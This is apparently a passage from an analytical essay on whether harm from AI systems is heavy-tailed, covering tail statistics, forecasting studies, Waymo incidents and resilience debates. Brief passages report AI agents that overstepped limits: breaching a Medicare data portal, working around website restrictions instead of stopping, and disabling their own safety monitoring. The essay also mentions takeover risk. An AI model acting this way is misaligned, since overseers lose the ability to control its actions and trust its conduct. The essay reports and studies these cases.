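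Commenters raised a different objection, that an insurer's losses have a limit. One supposed that the bill might be $10 billion if every insured building burned down. Another pointed out that past claims could follow a power law perfectly even if the tail stopped at some maximum. They have some support from Downey (2022), who notes in *The Student-t model of Long-Tailed Distributions* that real data usually drop off faster than a true power law at the extreme.

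A limit makes the expected loss finite, but the tail can still be important. Suppose the number of deaths in an event follows a power law with α equal to 1, from one death up to a limit of 8 billion. The mean is the natural logarithm of 8 billion, or about 23 deaths. Events that kill between 1 and 10 people contribute about 2.3 deaths to that mean, and so does every other tenfold range, including 800 million to 8 billion. The table shows how the result changes with α.

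| Tail exponent α | Mean deaths per event | Share left after preventing the smallest 95% of events | Share from events with over 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 14% | almost 0% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 37% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 23 | 87% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 380 | 99% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 89,000 | 99.98% | 68% |

The post's conclusion therefore still holds with a limit on losses when α is 1 or less, but it becomes much weaker as α rises. According to *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), war deaths behave like a very heavy-tailed quantity until they approach the limit set by the world's population.

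The post also assumes that small and large fires have different causes, so that preventing small ones does nothing about large ones, which isn't always true. *Tail Events and Black Swans* uses forest fires as an example of a long tail because fire spreads easily from tree to tree. If large fires start the way small ones do, preventing 95% of all ignitions would prevent about 95% of large fires. The expected loss would also fall by 95%, however heavy the tail was, provided the mean was finite. Fixing small problems is much more useful when they share causes with the large ones.

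The post also argues that there are too many possible problems to fix individually. If failures arise when any six of 100 subsystems interact, it counts a trillion places where something could go wrong. (There are actually about 1.2 billion sets of six, which is still far too many.) One commenter replied that these failures are numerous but not necessarily likely, and another that large technology companies build complex software by fixing bugs as they appear. The post's author agreed, but answered that such software can be full of bugs because its bugs rarely kill anyone. He gave the example of Knight Capital, a large trading firm that a single software error effectively ruined in about 45 minutes in 2012.

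### Losses that nobody survives

When a loss exceeds an insurer's liability limit, somebody else bears the rest, but human extinction would leave nobody to bear it. A limit of 8 billion deaths also counts only people alive today, while existential risk includes the permanent loss of everything humanity might have achieved later.

Repetition matters more in this case, because later gains can't make up for a fatal loss. A 1% risk of extinction each year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century. The record is also less informative, because any society that looks back will find that it has survived so far, whatever the risk was. It therefore can't simply apply the rule of three to its own survival. It can still learn from near misses and smaller accidents, to the extent that they share causes with fatal ones, but it can't wait for the first fatal accident before fixing the problem.

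Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the risk of an existential catastrophe as limitless, because their formula divides by the ability to cope with an accident, which would be zero. Taken literally, this would make precautions impossible to compare, because cutting the probability from 10% to 1% would leave the risk infinite. Their argument about nines works better, because it compares probabilities of ruin. The textbook suggests a target probability of less than 0.01% per century, which at a constant rate would mean an expected survival time of more than a million years. Neither measure determines how much people should give up today to gain another nine.

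## Is harm from AI heavy-tailed, and who disputes it?

Hendrycks's textbook has no data on whether harm from AI is heavy-tailed. He argues instead from the characteristics of AI and the systems that will use it. He expects AI to become part of highly connected systems, where one error can set off others. Those systems are also too complex for anyone to foresee everything they might do. Because AI is new, its rarest failures may not have had time to happen. He adds that faster technological progress makes surprises more frequent.

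### Connection, complexity and novelty

Connection is the only one of these features that gives a direct reason to expect a heavy tail. Complexity and novelty are reasons to be unsure how AI will fail. A new chess program might be complicated and play in ways nobody expected, but the worst it can do is lose. Faster progress could bring more surprises per decade without making the largest ones larger.

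Still, ignorance matters in forecasting. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that harm follows a power law with a tail exponent α of 3, but thinks there is a 10% chance that α is 1. They should put the chance of an event at least 1,000 times the minimum size at about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that α is 1, because if α were 3, the chance would be one in a billion. So ignorance can justify caution, but the forecaster still needs some reason to give the heavier tail a probability of 10% rather than 0.001%.

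How much connection adds to the tail depends on how far failures spread. Suppose each failure triggers m others on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution. If m is 0.5, the chance that a cascade exceeds 100 failures is less than one in a billion. If m is 0.9, about 1.7% of cascades exceed 100 failures, but practically none exceed 10,000. If m is 1, about 8% exceed 100 and 0.8% exceed 10,000, and the tail is a power law with α = 0.5. If m is above 1, some cascades continue until nothing is left to fail. A connected system can therefore have a thin tail if failures tend to die out. The textbook gives no estimate of m for AI.

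Many failures can also happen at once without one causing another. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), companies that use AI depend on a few model providers. Insurers may be able to absorb a large loss at one customer, but they can't easily price the risk of a provider failure that affects many customers at once.

A series of outages in November 2026 may have had a shared cause. Within about a week, Microsoft's office software failed worldwide, customers of several large US banks reported outages, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. Airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights that day, according to *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Wall Street and National Security Agency sources told Congress that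 organisations had overwhelmed their systems by rushing out updates to protect them from AI hackers. The homeland security secretary instead suggested that AI-written code had set off a ripple effect, and the aviation agency had trouble with old equipment. If the rushed updates were the cause, AI contributed to many failures at once without any AI system malfunctioning.

### Can anyone predict a black swan?

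The textbook says there are good theoretical reasons to believe that, with AI, a black swan "is on the cards". This prediction is consistent with the textbook's definition, which requires only that a black swan be "largely unpredictable to most people". The textbook counts both the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 on that basis. People can also expect a surprise without knowing what it will be.

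The textbook suggests that a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict very quickly, would be a black swan today because few people are aware of the possibility. Under this definition, flash wars would stop being black swans if a popular film taught most people about them, even though they would be just as dangerous.

The definition also blurs the difference between events that most people didn't predict and events they couldn't have predicted. Before COVID-19, listening to epidemiologists would have helped. Only general precautions, such as limiting an AI system's permissions, can help against a danger that nobody has imagined.

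### Models of extreme losses

Some researchers have tried to derive extreme losses from theory. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system that is safe until some quantity crosses a threshold, at which point the system jumps to a harmful state. The quantity might be computing power, or the intensity of attacks on the system. It varies at random, and in the main version of the model the loss grows as a power of the distance past the threshold:

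loss ∝ (distance past the threshold)^q

If the loss grows as the distance to the power q, and the distance has a Pareto tail with exponent k, the loss has a Pareto tail with exponent k/q. The loss is then heavy-tailed, but the distance already was. If the distance is exponentially distributed, the loss is heavy-tailed only when q is above 1. In Perrier's working example, the system's state grows as the square root of the distance. If the loss is the square of the state, one option he mentions, then q is 1 and the tail is not heavy.

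Perrier also considers a state that grows without limit as the quantity approaches the threshold from above. This would give a power law for almost any random quantity, because a small chance of landing very close to the threshold becomes a small chance of an enormous loss. But the damage would be worst just past the threshold and milder further on, which seems odd for something like computing power. The model isn't based on data, so it can show which assumptions lead to a heavy tail but not whether they hold for AI.

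Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that black swans are "inevitable" in complex AI systems. In their model, an agent has mistaken beliefs about the world and chooses the plan that looks best given those beliefs. A black swan occurs when that plan turns out far worse than the best one available. Suppose the agent values its chosen plan at 10 when it is really worth −90. If the agent values the best plan at 0 or more, and that estimate is off by at most 5, the best plan is really worth at least −5. The agent therefore loses at least 85 by not choosing it.

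Jin and Lee prove that this can't happen if there are only two possible states or a single step. With at least three states and two steps, there are always mistaken beliefs that would lead to catastrophe. Such failures are therefore possible, but they are inevitable only if people also keep underrating some dangers. Jin and Lee defend this assumption by pointing out that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks and keep discovering new kinds of attack. This is a plausible reason to expect surprises, but their measure is a difference between two averages, so it can't show whether a few extreme losses account for most of the harm.

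### What researchers have measured

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested whether evaluations can forecast a model's worst failures. It used a method by Jones and colleagues that scores each input by how close the model comes to failing on it. The method plots the highest scores against how rare they are on a logarithmic scale, fits a straight line, and extends it to the much larger number of inputs the model will meet after release.

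On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Such forecasts fail partly because the evaluation may contain no examples of a rare and dangerous kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a harmful request, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts after release will include about a hundred.

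Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models so that the forecast would be more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "evaluation" and a large "deployment", measured the forecast's error, and adjusted the model to reduce it. To stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they blocked adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and in the other, an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became. "Calibration" means correcting the forecast afterwards, without changing the model.

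| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Training only to reduce risk (or raise return) | below 6 | 15 |
| The same, with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |

The trained models were also safer. These results support Hendrycks's warning about clean test records, but they also suggest that developers can change the shape of a tail, not just try to estimate it. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have, and most of the tasks were artificial. The scores measure how close a model is to failure, not how much harm a failure does.

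*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) looked at the severity of errors instead. Wang gave 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 10,000 questions each and had other models score the answers from 0 for correct to 4 for a confident fabrication. No model's errors followed a pure power law. A stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential, fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, and an ordinary exponential for the other four. Because the scale has only nine levels and stops at 4, Wang uses "heavy-tailed" only for the shape within that range.

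Harm could be heavy-tailed even if an exponential fits the severity scores, because nobody knows how much more harm each extra point represents. Wang also measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, using a slope b borrowed from earthquake research. Each extra point of severity divides the number of errors by 10^b. Human ratings of 15 models gave b between 0.72 and 1.27. If each point meant ten times as much harm, harm would follow a power law with α equal to b, up to the end of the scale, which would be an extremely heavy tail. If each point only doubled the harm, α would be between about 2.4 and 4.2, and the tail would be fairly mild.

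Data on real incidents have a similar problem. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 incidents from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found the strongest concentration in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. But the database only ranks severity, so a "severe" incident might be twice as bad as a "moderate" one or a thousand times as bad. *RiskNet* (2026) reports an approximate power law in the number of news stories about each incident, but that number measures attention, which can be heavy-tailed even if harm isn't.

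No one appears to have published a distribution fitted to financial or human losses from AI incidents. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), systematic claim histories for AI agents don't exist yet. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) likewise finds too few historical losses to estimate how strongly AI catastrophes would be correlated, and suggests using cloud outages and similar events as substitutes. With enough records, researchers could test a power law for AI losses against a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff, as *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) does for cyber risks.

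*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes the most direct statement about AI losses, warning that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control tail risks. It finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use, while the largest possible loss from a single incident seems to be rising. If both trends continue, the typical loss record will look better even though the worst possible losses are growing.

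### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the best safety records of any AI system that can kill people. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its taxis had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that people would normally report to the police (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

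Waymo's figures are evidence against a simple version of the tail argument, in which software prevents the common minor accidents but not the rare terrible ones. In these figures, serious crashes have fallen more than minor ones, and an injury crash involving a Waymo is less than a third as likely to be serious as one involving a human driver.

But on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had already paused them once that year, after similar incidents in May, but its fixes had not solved the problem. There were no collisions or injuries.

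These are rare inputs of the kind Hendrycks described in 2021, and they did little harm. They also show how cars that share software can fail together. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a new kind of road closure. On average, one will get it wrong. If 1,000 cars run the same software, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it can't handle the closure, the average is still one mistake, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 will get it wrong. The size of the fleet limits the damage, but an average per mile is a poor measure of this risk. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so older miles may not describe the current cars.

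The wider incident record contains little information about severe accidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), raters classed 96% of autonomous-vehicle incidents as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial", too few to establish a trend in severity.

### Small incidents with AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have a worse record than Waymo, though most known incidents have been small. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, although the prime minister called the direct effects minor. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions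 on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

The small size of these incidents is only weak evidence about how large one could get. If losses followed a power law with α = 1, which has an infinite mean, there would still be an 83% chance that none of 19 independent incidents exceeded 100 times the minimum size.

Extrapolating from small failures can also be misleading. Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but were too low for 17 of the 21 models and came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count for only four. Most minor errors were mistakes in recalling facts, while fabrications were common among the severe ones.

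Small incidents are useful warnings because developers can learn about causes from them, even though they can't be used to estimate a tail exponent. If an agent works around a restriction on a website today, an agent with access to a power grid might do the same there, and the damage would depend mostly on what it could reach. Developers can fix such problems while the damage is small, and Jin and Lee recommend learning from failures small enough to recover from. This works only if someone notices the failures, and agents can interfere with the monitoring meant to catch them. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

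### Harm that accumulates

Several objections apply to the idea that AI catastrophe would be a tail event, though the people who raised them were not necessarily responding to Hendrycks. One is that catastrophe might come from many small harms. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover. For example, if each of 1,000 disruptions removed 0.5% of society's remaining ability to recover, less than 1% would be left. No single disruption would look extreme, so anyone watching only for extreme events would miss the danger.

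Hendrycks's textbook makes much the same point just before its section on tail events. It describes how organisations "drift into failure" through minor decisions and suggests that society could likewise drift toward an existential risk. For instance, competition might lead a company to spend less on security, allowing someone to steal a powerful model and use it to make a pathogen. The textbook therefore recommends broad measures as well as ones aimed at particular catastrophes.

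One reply is that a gradual process can be a tail event too. The textbook counts the internet as one, although it took decades to develop. If harms multiply each other, as in the security example, their combined effect could also be heavy-tailed even when the individual harms aren't. But this reply makes the claim harder to test, because almost any catastrophe counts as a single extreme event over a long enough period. It also means people should monitor slow trends, such as dependence on AI, rather than the worst incident so far.

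### If catastrophe is likely

Others think an AI catastrophe is too likely to call a tail event, which the textbook defines as having a very low probability. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human extinction is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

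If they are right, the statistics of heavy tails matter little. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, however smaller accidents are distributed. Calling this a tail risk could even do harm by suggesting that it is unlikely.

A defender of Hendrycks could answer that the tail argument is meant for people who doubt these high estimates. Even a 0.1% chance of catastrophe means 8 million expected deaths, which gives them a reason to support safety work without accepting that takeover is likely. But that reasoning requires only a small probability of an enormous loss, as in the textbook's lottery, and not a heavy-tailed distribution of harms.

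### Resilience without probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many predictions about AI, object to basing policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate this probability and no theory from which to derive it, which leaves only forecasters' personal judgments. With Rishi Bommasani, they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI is transformative, but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

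Hendrycks agrees with part of this. He writes in his textbook that it is unrealistic to estimate risk when black swans are possible, and he recommends backups, fail-safes and looser connections between systems. These measures can make a tail thinner even if nobody knows its exponent. In the cascade model above, reducing m from 1 to 0.9 makes cascades of more than 10,000 failures practically impossible.

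Taleb's recent remarks about AI also favour protection over precise forecasts, but they concern financial markets and are not evidence for or against Hendrycks's claim about harm from AI systems. In January 2025, after Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day and reduced its market value by $589 billion, he warned that future falls could be two or three times as large, according to Fortune (2025). In an interview covered by The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he said that the rise in AI shares depended too much on a few companies and that investors were underpricing tail risk, and he advised them to hedge.

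Hendrycks and the advocates of resilience disagree largely about whether society would survive its first extreme failure. If AI's effects arrive no faster than institutions change, people will probably see smaller failures first and have time to adapt. If one failure could be fatal, resilience has to include preventing it. Governments must then decide how much to restrict a technology before it has done serious damage, and to do that they need at least a rough idea of how likely the failure is.
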